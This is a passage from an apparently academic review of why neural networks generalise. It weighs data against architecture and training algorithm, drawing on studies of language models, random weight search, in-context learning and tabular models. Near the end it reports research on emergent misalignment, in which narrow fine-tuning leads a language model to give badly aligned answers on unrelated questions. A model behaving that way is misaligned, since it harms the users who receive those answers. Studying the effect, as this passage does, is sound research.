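A simplified case shows why this is a separate factor. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs lie along a line from 0 to 1 according to how dog-like they look, with cats below 0.5 and dogs above it. The learner can put its threshold anywhere on the line, and always puts it midway between the most dog-like cat and the least dog-like dog in its training set. If the photographs are spread evenly along the line, the average error is nearly 5% with ten examples and shrinks gradually with more. Now suppose that no photographs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and that they are spread evenly over the rest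 of the line. With ten examples, the same learner has at least an 88% chance of making no errors.

The learner and its set of possible thresholds are the same in both cases. The set becomes smaller only if we count all the thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 as one function because they agree on every photograph that occurs. To count them that way, we have to know where the photographs fall, which is a fact about the data.

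### Changing the architecture

The best evidence that differences in data matter more than differences in learners comes from language models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or snapshots of models saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one body of text against its loss on another, or against its loss on the correct answers to a set of test questions. The checkpoints from a single training set-up fall along a curve, which shows how one loss changes with the other. If a change to the set-up moves the models onto a new curve, it has altered that relationship.

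A change of training text moved the curve a long way, and a change of architecture hardly moved it. The comparison covered Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward where a transformer looks back at the earlier tokens themselves. These are the average losses on five sets of test questions after about 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training text | Llama, 417 million parameters | Mamba, 421 million parameters |
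|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, copyrighted text removed | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Switching architecture changed the average by at most 0.16, while switching text changed it by up to 0.87. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found little or no effect on the curves from model size, the length of text a model could take in, or the optimiser settings they tried.

However, the curves do not show how far along them a model will get. A poor architecture could need ten times the computation to reach a given loss on its training text and still lie on the same curve as a good one. Models trained with Adam, a common optimiser, generally did not converge in this set-up, and the team left them out of the analysis, so the curves do not show the large effect of that choice of optimiser.

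The range of learners was also narrow. Llama and Mamba both came out of years in which engineers selected architectures for low loss on text, so they may well share whatever biases help lower that loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that current architectures might encode very similar inductive biases. They also cite work in which gradually deepening a model during training changed how its loss on text translated into accuracy on tasks.

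Part of the data effect is relevance to the tests. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages filtered for educational value, and one of the five tests, MMLU, consists of exam questions. Mamba's loss on MMLU was 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.04 after training on C4. This one test accounts for two thirds of the gap of 0.87. The finding that a model does better on exams after reading educational text is useful, but it doesn't explain what makes text learnable.

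Image generators also converge when they learn from the same data. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. In 2023 Huijie Zhang, Qing Qu and colleagues reported that diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures often produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, provided that the steps added no further randomness. Mathematically, the distribution of images determines the ideal way to remove noise at every step, so any two models that learn the distribution accurately must agree. The result does not explain how any of the models learned the distribution from a finite sample.

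### Removing gradient descent

A more drastic intervention is not to train the learner at all. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested several ways of finding weights without gradients. The simplest was to guess the weights at random, the random search that Wilson cites. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew every weight between −1 and 1 and kept only the networks that classified all the training images correctly. These networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which works through the examples in small batches.

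Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation does not need gradient descent. They proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis, that weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well occupy far more of the weight space than those that fit it and generalise badly. If this were true of networks in general, almost any search would find a good setting, and the choice of algorithm would matter little.

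In a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their comparison. They compared guessed and trained networks only within bands of similar loss, after rescaling the weights. Without the bands, gradient descent would have done far better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem in the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for such a network and produce large outputs. Once every training image is on the correct side of the boundary, large outputs make the loss tiny, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls. Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 LeNets to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, trained networks averaged 83.6% on test images and those with guessed weights averaged 82.8%. With properly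 scaled starting weights, trained networks averaged 96.3%, while the guessed networks' accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change which class such a network picks.

When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from randomly guessed networks that already fitted the training images perfectly, it improved nearly all of them. Wider networks also did better when trained, but not when guessed. So gradient descent has a helpful bias of its own. Still, random guessing reached nearly 83% accuracy from 16 images, where a coin flip would get 50%, so the architecture and the structure of the digits together can produce substantial generalisation without gradient descent.

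The computation needed for guessing grows exponentially with the size of the training set, which is why these experiments stopped at about 32 images. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached larger training sets by restricting every weight to +1 or −1 and borrowing a method from statistical physics. The method takes a random walk among networks and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed gives an estimate of how many networks have each combination, and therefore of how accurate a typical network that fits the training set would be on the test set.

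Pakman and colleagues compared gradient descent with the typical network that fits the same training data. In most of their comparisons, which covered three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient descent shrank as the training set grew. With 30 training images from MNIST and their basic architecture, the typical fitting network scored 28.5% on the test set and gradient descent scored 58.7%. With 600 images the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. For a deeper network on MNIST, however, the gap grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. They think the general trend explains why earlier tests disagreed, since Peleg and Hein used very few examples and a team that found support for the volume hypothesis used many. If the trend extends to ordinary networks, more data can partly make up for a weaker training algorithm, and the algorithm's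 importance depends on the amount of data.

Theory from a simpler model makes it unlikely that one answer will hold for all networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The task is possible because the table has low rank, which means that a few patterns of rows and columns generate all of it.

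Alexander and colleagues proved that as the network gets wider, guessing deteriorates until it is no better than drawing a single set of weights and ignoring the measurements. The theorem covers networks with an antisymmetric activation function or none. For networks with no activation function and suitably normalised random weights, they also proved that guessing becomes perfect as depth increases. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent generalises well in this model. The structure of the hidden table is the same throughout, yet how well guessing works depends on the network's width and depth. Good structure in the data is therefore not enough to ensure generalisation, even for learners that fit all their training data.

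The volumes in the volume hypothesis depend on the data as well as the architecture, so the hypothesis can't be used to credit the architecture alone. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of the same dataset. They measured the volume around each solution by moving the weights in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on a small sample found large-volume solutions that generalised badly. Other solutions also fitted the small sample and generalised much better, but their volumes were so small that training on that sample never reached them.

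Adding data shrank nearly all solutions, but the bad ones shrank faster, so the good ones became relatively large. This poses a problem for the view that flat solutions generalise better, which Wilson uses to explain the success of large networks. Fan and colleagues suggest that the view holds among solutions for a fixed training set, but fails when comparing solutions from training sets of different sizes. Their measurements in two smaller problems, a spiral-shaped classification task and modular arithmetic, did not show the same preference for large solutions.

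### Weakening the learner's bias

Guessing removes gradient descent but leaves the architecture's own bias in place. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) adjusted that bias by changing the spread of the random starting weights, while keeping the data the same. Their networks learned functions that take seven binary digits and return a 0 or a 1. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and was tested on the other 64. A function counts as simple here if its list of outputs has a short compressed description. Untrained networks computed simple functions quite often when the spread was 1, but mostly computed complicated ones when it was 8.

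Both kinds of network fitted the 64 training examples perfectly. When the target function was simple, the networks with the smaller spread made far fewer errors on the test inputs. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Mingard and colleagues also considered a learner with no bias, which picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) functions that fit the training examples. This learner does no better than chance on the remaining inputs, however simple the target is and however structured the data are as a result.

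The learner needed a surprisingly strong bias towards simple functions. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of description, so a learner with a weak preference for simple functions will still nearly always pick a complicated one. When the starting weights had a spread of 1, the probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit, which cancels the growth in the number of functions. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that bias was too weak. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar effect in larger networks trained on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, where a wider spread led to more test errors, though they could not do the full calculation for networks of that size.

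They separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from that of how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well. This suggests a more defensible way to credit the data. Perhaps all successful architectures share a strong enough bias towards simple functions, and the remaining differences, such as the 35-point gap between Inception and the perceptron, concern only the second question. One could then treat the shared bias as background and look to the data for the rest of the explanation.

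Even so, the shared bias would be a fact about how people build networks. Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined untrained networks and found that a bias towards simple functions depends on a network's components and is not inherent in neural networks. These components include rectified linear units (which output zero for any negative input), connections that skip layers, and layer normalisation (which keeps signals at a steady scale). The bias looks universal because almost everyone uses the same components, but others can bias a network towards functions of any chosen complexity.

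### Which properties of data produce in-context learning

The opposite kind of experiment keeps the network and changes the data. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It is a good test because researchers can switch it on and off by changing the training data. Language models acquired this ability although nobody had designed the architecture or the training objective to produce it.

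In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues investigated whether the statistics of language cause in-context learning. Words come in bursts, so a rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear there again. Most words are rare, and many have more than one meaning. To vary such properties one at a time, the team used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A small transformer received eight images, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels in its weights.

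In "bursty" training sequences, the character that the network had to label appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so that copying the most frequent label would not work. In the other sequences, the characters were random. To test for in-context learning, the team showed the network four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random. The network could work out the right answer only from these examples, and guessing would score 50%.

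The network learned better from context when more of the training sequences were bursty. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, also helped. So did giving each character several possible labels, or using varied drawings of it instead of one repeated image. Burstiness and a large number of characters were both necessary for learning from context. In most of these experiments, changes that improved learning from context weakened memory for the fixed labels. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one network when the frequencies of the characters followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, so that the second most common character appeared about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern.

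This clearly demonstrates that specific, measurable properties of data can cause a specific ability. But Chan and colleagues then trained recurrent networks with the same number of parameters on the same kind of data. These networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory, did not learn in context. Transformers trained on data without the right properties also failed. In that experiment the ability required both the right data and the transformer architecture, so it would make no sense to say that the data contributed 60% of it.

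Later work suggests that the architecture is less decisive than it seemed. In *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (2023), Ivan Lee, Nan Jiang and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick compared thirteen architectures, including recurrent and convolutional ones, and found that all of them could learn in context under some conditions, though they differed greatly in how efficiently and consistently they did so. The recurrent networks' failure on Omniglot was therefore specific to those networks in that set-up, and the data may have the same effect on more kinds of learner than Chan and colleagues had reason to think.

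### Tabular data

If networks succeed on photographs because photographs have a certain structure, they should do worse on data without it. Batterman and Woodward use tables to test this. A hospital's table might have a row for each patient and columns for age, blood pressure, postcode and insurance type. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, but neighbouring columns may be unrelated, and rearranging them loses no information. Citing studies from around 2022, Batterman and Woodward report that networks do considerably worse on tables than on images, and that on tables they do worse than methods based on decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether the patient is over 65, so it handles abrupt thresholds easily.

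In one of the best-known studies of this contest, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux altered the tables to find out what gave trees their advantage. When they smoothed the relation between columns and labels in the training set, the trees got worse and the networks were hardly affected. When they mixed the columns by a random rotation, the networks outperformed the trees. Both changes are interventions on the data in Woodward's sense, and the results support the view that the networks of the time suited smooth relations and that trees suited irregular ones tied to individual columns.

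Then a neural network overtook the trees on small tables. TabPFN is a transformer that Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg trained on millions of artificial tables, which a program generated from randomly chosen networks of cause and effect. Given a new table with only some rows labelled, it uses in-context learning to predict the missing labels in a single pass, with no change to its weights. In *Nature* in January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that it beat all previous methods, including carefully tuned trees, by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Its successor TabPFN-2.5, released that November, raised the intended limit to 50,000 rows.

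Batterman and Woodward's inference therefore needs revising. A network now predicts the hospital's table well, although the table is no smoother than it was in 2022 and its columns are no more like pixels. The earlier failures showed that networks which start from random weights and see only one table of modest size have an unsuitable bias for it, not that neural networks need image-like data. Batterman and Woodward had limited their claim to networks "as currently configured", and their more general point, that success depends on a fit between the learner and the data, still holds. But tables are no longer evidence that smoothness or local correlation in particular is indispensable.

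TabPFN also makes it harder to separate the data from the learner. The credit for its bias could go to the artificial tables it was trained on, or to the designers of the program that generated them, who put their own assumptions about real tables into the network by choosing what kinds of cause and effect the program would generate. For a hospital that wants predictions about 2,000 patients, all of this is part of the learner, because it was settled before the first patient's record arrived. Similarly, when a company fine-tunes a language model on its own documents, the web text from the first stage of training is data to the developer who collected it but part of the learner's inductive bias to the company. Anyone who credits the data therefore has to specify which data they mean and at what point they consider the learner finished.

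## What an adequate explanation would have to do

Researchers who say they have explained generalisation may mean any of four things. They may have proved a bound, which is an upper limit on a network's error, or found a correlate, which is a quantity that rises and falls with the error. They may be able to predict the error's value before anyone measures it. Or they may have described a mechanism, the steps by which training on some examples produces a network that works on others. Researchers can achieve any one without the others, so success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

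### Bounds, correlates, predictions and mechanisms

A bound on a network's error can be correct without helping to explain why the network works. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give the example of ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25.6 million weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the number of possible networks, N, is finite, and a classical bound limits the gap between training and test error to about √(ln N / 2m), where m is the number of training images. Here ln N is about 568 million, so the bound is informative only with more than 284 million images, yet ResNet-50 does well after training on ImageNet's 1.28 million. The bound would also hold equally for any other program of that size and for any kind of data.

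Much tighter bounds can also fail to explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the method behind the 16.6% guarantee for CIFAR-10, which applies to a compressed version of the network. The bound adds a complexity penalty to the compressed network's training error. Zhang and Louis found that this training error was large and grew with the training set until it was close to the test error. The core of the penalty hardly changed with training set size, for either CIFAR-10 or the much easier MNIST. The guarantee is still valid, but it is tight largely because compression raises the training error, which is almost zero in the original network.

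A bound proportional to √(p/m) falls as m grows, but if it falls from 500% to 300%, it is still vacuous, and the true error could have risen or fallen. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless credits loose bounds with helping to explain why networks often generalise better with more data.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, built a deliberately absurd example of a correlate of generalisation. They rounded the weights of some networks and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance through double descent and through grokking, in which a network first memorises its training set and only much later starts to do well on new examples. Counting primes requires no test labels, which would be an advantage in a serious measure, but adjusting the number of prime weights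 would not help an engineer improve a network.

More plausible correlates can have the same defect. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Theorists can bound its error by the size of its weights. But doubling every weight after training makes the bound worse without moving the boundary or changing the error. The size of the weights therefore does not cause the error in the interventionist sense. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes the size of the weights as an effect of the data and the algorithm together. It can stand in for an unknown property of the data as long as nobody disturbs the relationship between the two.

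Ordinary changes to training can greatly alter a network's path norm with little effect on its test error. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route through the network. Zhang and Louis calculated it for ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm began at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and did not move consistently in one direction. With Adam at a tenth of that rate, it began between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three set-ups.

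Scaling laws show that accurate prediction does not require knowing the mechanism. Suppose a language model's loss is 0.8 above its floor after a billion tokens of training and 0.4 above it after ten billion. If the power law continues, the excess will be 0.2 after a hundred billion. A company can plan a training run from this forecast without knowing why the excess halves with each tenfold increase in data. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler described the orbits accurately in the early 1600s, but their shape went unexplained until Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687.

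Chatterjee and Zielinski propose a mechanism for generalisation, though nobody has a tight guarantee for it. At each step, gradient descent computes the change in weights that would reduce the loss on each example, then averages these changes. The average is large when the changes for many examples agree and small when they differ. Training therefore moves the weights mostly in directions that help many examples at once, which are likely to help new examples too. Chatterjee and Zielinski call this agreement between examples coherence.

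In their simplest illustration, a linear model with six weights learns from four examples. Each example has one input that no other example uses. In the "real" dataset, all the examples also share a sixth input, whose average gradient is four times as large as that of each training example's private input. Starting from zero, the shared weight reaches 0.8 and each of the four private weights reaches 0.2, which together fit the training examples exactly. On a fifth example, which was not used in training, the private weight is still zero, so the model's output is 0.8 times the correct value. In the "random" dataset the sixth input is always zero, so the model can only memorise, and its output on the fifth example is 0.

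The example shows how the same algorithm can memorise one dataset and generalise from another. It does not give the test error of a real network, and Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that a tight guarantee for practical problems is not yet possible.

### Published criteria

Several groups have written down what a theory of generalisation should achieve. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set five conditions for a bound. Chatterjee and Zielinski took over some of these and added others to make a list of seven for theories in general. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, drew up their own seven for any method of predicting error. The three lists overlap a good deal:

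| Requirement | Nagarajan and Kolter | Chatterjee and Zielinski | Valle-Pérez and Louis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the difficulty of the data, such as the share of wrong labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improves with more training data, as the real error does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflects the architecture | Width and depth | Width and depth | All differences |
| Applies to the trained network without modification | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
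| Comes close to the true error | Yes | Only as an ultimate goal | Yes |
| Reflects the choice of training algorithm | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Covers early stopping, and training with or without random batches | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Covers many tasks, losses and types of network | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Is cheap to compute | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Comes with a proof | Taken for granted | Not listed | Yes |

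Nagarajan and Kolter added the condition about training data because they found that leading bounds violated it. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on MNIST samples of different sizes. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times the data would cut the error by nearly two thirds but make the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds depend on the size of the weights, or on how far they move in training, and both grew with the training set. The problem was less severe when the networks trained on larger batches.

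Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that no refinement of such a bound could succeed in certain settings. The bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. Theorists can shrink the class by removing functions that training would never select. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank it as far as possible, keeping only functions that gradient descent finds and whose test error is at most some small ε. Even then, the best possible bound on the gap was above 1 − ε.

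Uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation because a learned classifier can be right almost everywhere and still have tiny irregularities in its boundary. Each such classifier is wrong on some ordinary sample of data that falls on its irregularities. A guarantee that covers every classifier on the same sample has to allow for these errors. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for particular constructed problems, and they note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. Most of the informative bounds for large networks avoid the difficulty by applying to a compressed or randomised network, so they do not meet the condition that a bound should cover the network as trained.

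Chatterjee and Zielinski use their own list to reject several popular accounts. One account holds that a network generalises if training is fast, because it sees each example too few times to depend on any one of them. They answer that an untrained network would then generalise perfectly, since its generalisation gap is zero. The account also leaves unexplained why networks do well on real data after training as long as it takes to memorise random labels, during which they see every example many times. Chatterjee and Zielinski also reject flatness as the fundamental explanation, partly because it does not cover the start of training, when the gap is zero simply because the weights do not yet depend on the data.

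That second objection seems too strong. An untrained network has no generalisation gap for a trivial reason, and a fully trained network could generalise well for a different reason. Their demand for generality is more convincing. Networks generalise with many kinds of hidden unit, on classification, regression and text generation, so an account that relies on a special property of rectified linear units cannot be a complete explanation.

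Dziugaite and colleagues were more concerned with how consistently a measure has to work. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The networks in each pair differed in one respect, such as depth, width, learning rate or the number of training examples. They then checked whether each of 24 measures correctly predicted which network in a pair had the larger generalisation error, across 1.6 million comparisons. For every measure, there was at least one change of settings for which its predictions were always wrong.

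An average would have hidden these failures. A measure that is always right for 99 changes and always wrong for the hundredth has an average error of only 1%, but it cannot be tracking the cause of generalisation in the hundredth case. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore judge a theory by its worst result, and require it to succeed under every change in a family chosen beforehand. They do not require success under every conceivable change, because no useful theory would meet that standard. Most measures worked well when the number of training examples changed. All of them had difficulty with changes in width, although width was also hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 possible comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

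Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their own bound against their list, using 19 architectures and five image collections. The bound predicts lower error when a network with random weights is more likely to label the whole training set correctly. It was informative and followed the effects of the data, the number of examples and the architecture, but it could not reflect the choice of training algorithm. Zhang and Louis later found that a bound of this type ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty, while a well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure calculated from the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three. However, both teams estimated the probability by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, which leaves out any features that the network learns during training.

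Simon and colleagues take physics as their model and say little about bounds. They want a fundamental theory, one that starts from the basic description of training and eventually derives its own assumptions. It should also be mathematical, predictive, intuitive, useful and comprehensive, covering the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights. Finally, they want it to be humble, meaning that theorists should state where it stops working.

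### Where the criteria conflict

No theory is likely to satisfy all these lists, because some of the demands conflict, most clearly rigour and accurate prediction. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 possible training sets lead to an error of 5% and the remaining one leads to 60%. The best forecast is about 5%, but a guarantee that covers every training set cannot be lower than 60%. Proofs usually set aside a small share of unlucky training sets, but they still have to cover the worst data distribution that their assumptions allow. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case. Valle-Pérez and Louis want a proof where possible, but think the right balance depends on the use. Someone choosing between architectures, for example, does not need a theorem if the theory ranks them reliably.

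Precision also conflicts with generality. Dziugaite and colleagues place the VC dimension at one extreme, since it ignores nearly all the details of a network and its data, and gets the effects of width and depth wrong. The error on held-out examples is at the other extreme, since it is precise but depends on every detail of the weights and the data. A theory has to lie between the two, giving up some precision to depend on fewer details.

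Researchers also disagree about simplified models. Chatterjee and Zielinski want a theory that applies to real networks, so they criticise the neural tangent kernel for describing infinitely wide ones. Simon and colleagues regard such limits as some of the best evidence that a theory is coming. Physicists learned about real gases in a similar way, by studying infinitely large ones. The two positions are compatible if the limit is a step towards a theory of real networks and someone tests how well it describes networks of ordinary size.

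Researchers also differ on whether an explanation has to be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge explanations largely by what they contribute to practice, and Simon and colleagues include usefulness among their criteria. Batterman and Woodward want to know why networks generalise, whether or not the answer helps anyone build them. They also separate this problem from interpretability, the effort to make a particular network's workings understandable to people. That separation is reasonable when explaining ordinary test error, but it is harder to maintain for unfamiliar inputs, where a network's behaviour depends on which of several possible rules it has learned.

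### Five tests for a theory of data

Most published criteria apply to quantities that researchers calculate from a trained network, but a theory of data has to start with the training data itself, such as photographs or text. The five tests below are this report's synthesis of the published lists, adapted to such theories: independence, discrimination, prediction, mechanism and reach. Usefulness is not included, because a theory could explain generalisation correctly without helping an engineer.

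Independence means that researchers can measure the structure without training the networks whose success it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the explanation risks being circular, because it could amount to saying that networks learn the data because the data have the kind of structure that networks learn. Coherence is not independent, since Chatterjee and Zielinski calculate it from gradients during training. It can also mislead, because the later layers of a network may treat all examples alike, and so have high coherence, while the first layer is memorising random labels. Word frequencies are independent, since researchers can count them in a body of text without training a network. The bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed comes close, since they can calculate it before training, but it depends on the architecture as well as the data.

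Some cases will be borderline. For example, a researcher might train a small network to measure some property of text, then use that property to predict how well much larger networks will perform. This is not circular, but it doesn't show what in the text the small network responded to. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, poses a more basic difficulty. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model helps to create its own training data, so nobody can examine all the data before training starts.

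A theory passes the test of discrimination only if the structure it proposes is absent, or much weaker, where networks fail to generalise. A theory that explained generalisation only by the gradual changes of brightness within photographs would fail, because the photographs in the random-label experiment had the same pixels with true labels and with random ones. The comparison also has to specify the networks. Neural networks seemed to handle tables poorly until TabPFN outperformed decision trees, so implying that tables are unlearnable would now count against a theory.

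A theory that appeals to structure in general terms can pass both of these tests and still fail on prediction, which requires giving numbers in advance. For example, the claim that deep networks can learn language because it is hierarchical would have been compatible with almost any loss curve. Jeffares and van der Schaar make a related point about the count of prime weights, arguing that an explanation has no support until it works beyond the observations it came from.

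The predicted numbers also have to be fairly accurate. Suppose a theory of text predicts a scaling exponent of 0.3 and the measured value is 0.1. The theory then implies that halving the excess loss takes about ten times as much data, when it actually takes about a thousand times as much. A theory that predicted only a power law would be consistent with either exponent.

A theory could predict the exponent exactly and still lack a mechanism. For example, someone might derive the exponent from word frequencies but be unable to say why gradient descent should learn common words before rare ones. The match might be a coincidence, or it might hold for only one architecture. The theory has to connect the structure in the data to changes in the weights, and the best way to test that connection is to alter the structure and see whether the network changes as expected.

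In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ran a check of this kind on a language model with 3 million parameters. Models like this develop an induction circuit, a group of components that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. Wang and Murfet changed how much the tokens in such repetitions counted during training. When these tokens counted for nothing, the circuit almost never formed. When they counted four times as much as usual, it formed sooner, and the model often had three copying components instead of the one or two that ordinary training produced.

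This is good evidence that repetition in text causes the circuit to form. But Wang and Murfet found the relevant tokens by measuring how an already trained model responded to each one, so the method fails the test of independence. Their experiment aimed to control training, not to explain it from the data alone, so this is not a criticism of it.

Reach, the most demanding of the five tests, requires a theory to cover what large models can do, not only their average loss or their behaviour on toy tasks. Suppose a theory predicted a language model's loss to three decimal places for every amount of training text. It would still fail this test if it gave no indication of when the model could write a working program, or how the model would respond to a request unlike anything in its training text.

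### Off-distribution behaviour

Off-distribution behaviour is especially hard to explain because low loss on the training distribution does not determine it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers by different methods, and so behave differently on new kinds of input. Tests on familiar inputs cannot tell such networks apart. The paper is concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Developers pursue alignment mostly by choosing or adjusting training data, so they need to know which of the possible solutions the data will produce.

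In a simple example, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise well-formed sequences of brackets, such as "(())", following an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but puts them in the wrong order, such as ")(". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking that the brackets are properly nested or by just counting them. Only testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, since it will reject them if it checks nesting and accept them if it counts.

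Wang and Murfet then added more sequences of certain kinds to the training data. The "almost nested" ones were well formed except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The "almost equal" ones had two brackets too many of one kind, and their closing brackets tended to run ahead of the opening ones. Both rules reject all of these, so the additions contained no direct evidence about which rule was correct. For each version of the data, Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks:

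| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

Trained on the original data, most networks counted and some checked nesting. With "almost nested" sequences added, all 100 counted. A theory that predicted only the loss on sequences like those in training would have missed this difference.

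The additions came from a theory of how data affect the choice between solutions. Singular learning theory measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, λ. If one halves the amount by which the loss may exceed its minimum, the volume of suitable weights around the solution shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ. A low λ means that many settings of the weights work about equally well. An idealised Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lower value of

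n · loss + λ · ln n

leaving out smaller terms. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ wins. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for sequences that would make one rule more complex relative to the other.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also infer from this formula that the learner may prefer a simpler but less accurate solution even if the training data favour the intended one. Suppose the simpler solution has a loss 0.001 higher and a λ that is lower by 10. The formula then favours it until n / ln n reaches 10,000, at about 117,000 examples, and favours the more accurate solution after that.

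The argument depends on gradient descent behaving somewhat like the Bayesian learner, which nobody has proved. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers first approached a simpler solution, then moved to a more complex one with lower loss, as the formula would imply if longer training acts like more data. The simpler solution generalised while the more complex one memorised, so a preference for simplicity does not always harm generalisation.

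Wang and Murfet's results give the theory mixed support. As predicted, the "almost nested" sequences raised the complexity of the nesting rule and left that of the counting rule nearly unchanged. Wang and Murfet also expected the "almost equal" sequences to raise the complexity of the counting rule, but it fell for both rules, and fell further for the nesting rule. The networks still shifted in the predicted direction, though not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that these changes to the data may have been too large for the theory, which describes very small ones.

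Some networks learn one rule and some learn the other, even when they have the same training data, so we cannot expect a theory of data to predict which rule a single network will learn. It could still go some way towards passing the test of reach by predicting what proportion of networks learn each rule.

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on questions well outside that task, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes this effect and why some questions bring out much worse answers than others. They varied the learning schedule to see whether training could reach a different solution, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

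Before the narrow fine-tuning, the team also recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question. From this they could predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be after the fine-tuning. The effect of the fine-tuning data therefore depended on what the model had learned earlier from other data. A theory that covered only the fine-tuning examples could describe them perfectly and still not predict which questions would bring out the bad behaviour.

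## Smoothness, low dimension and correlations in the data

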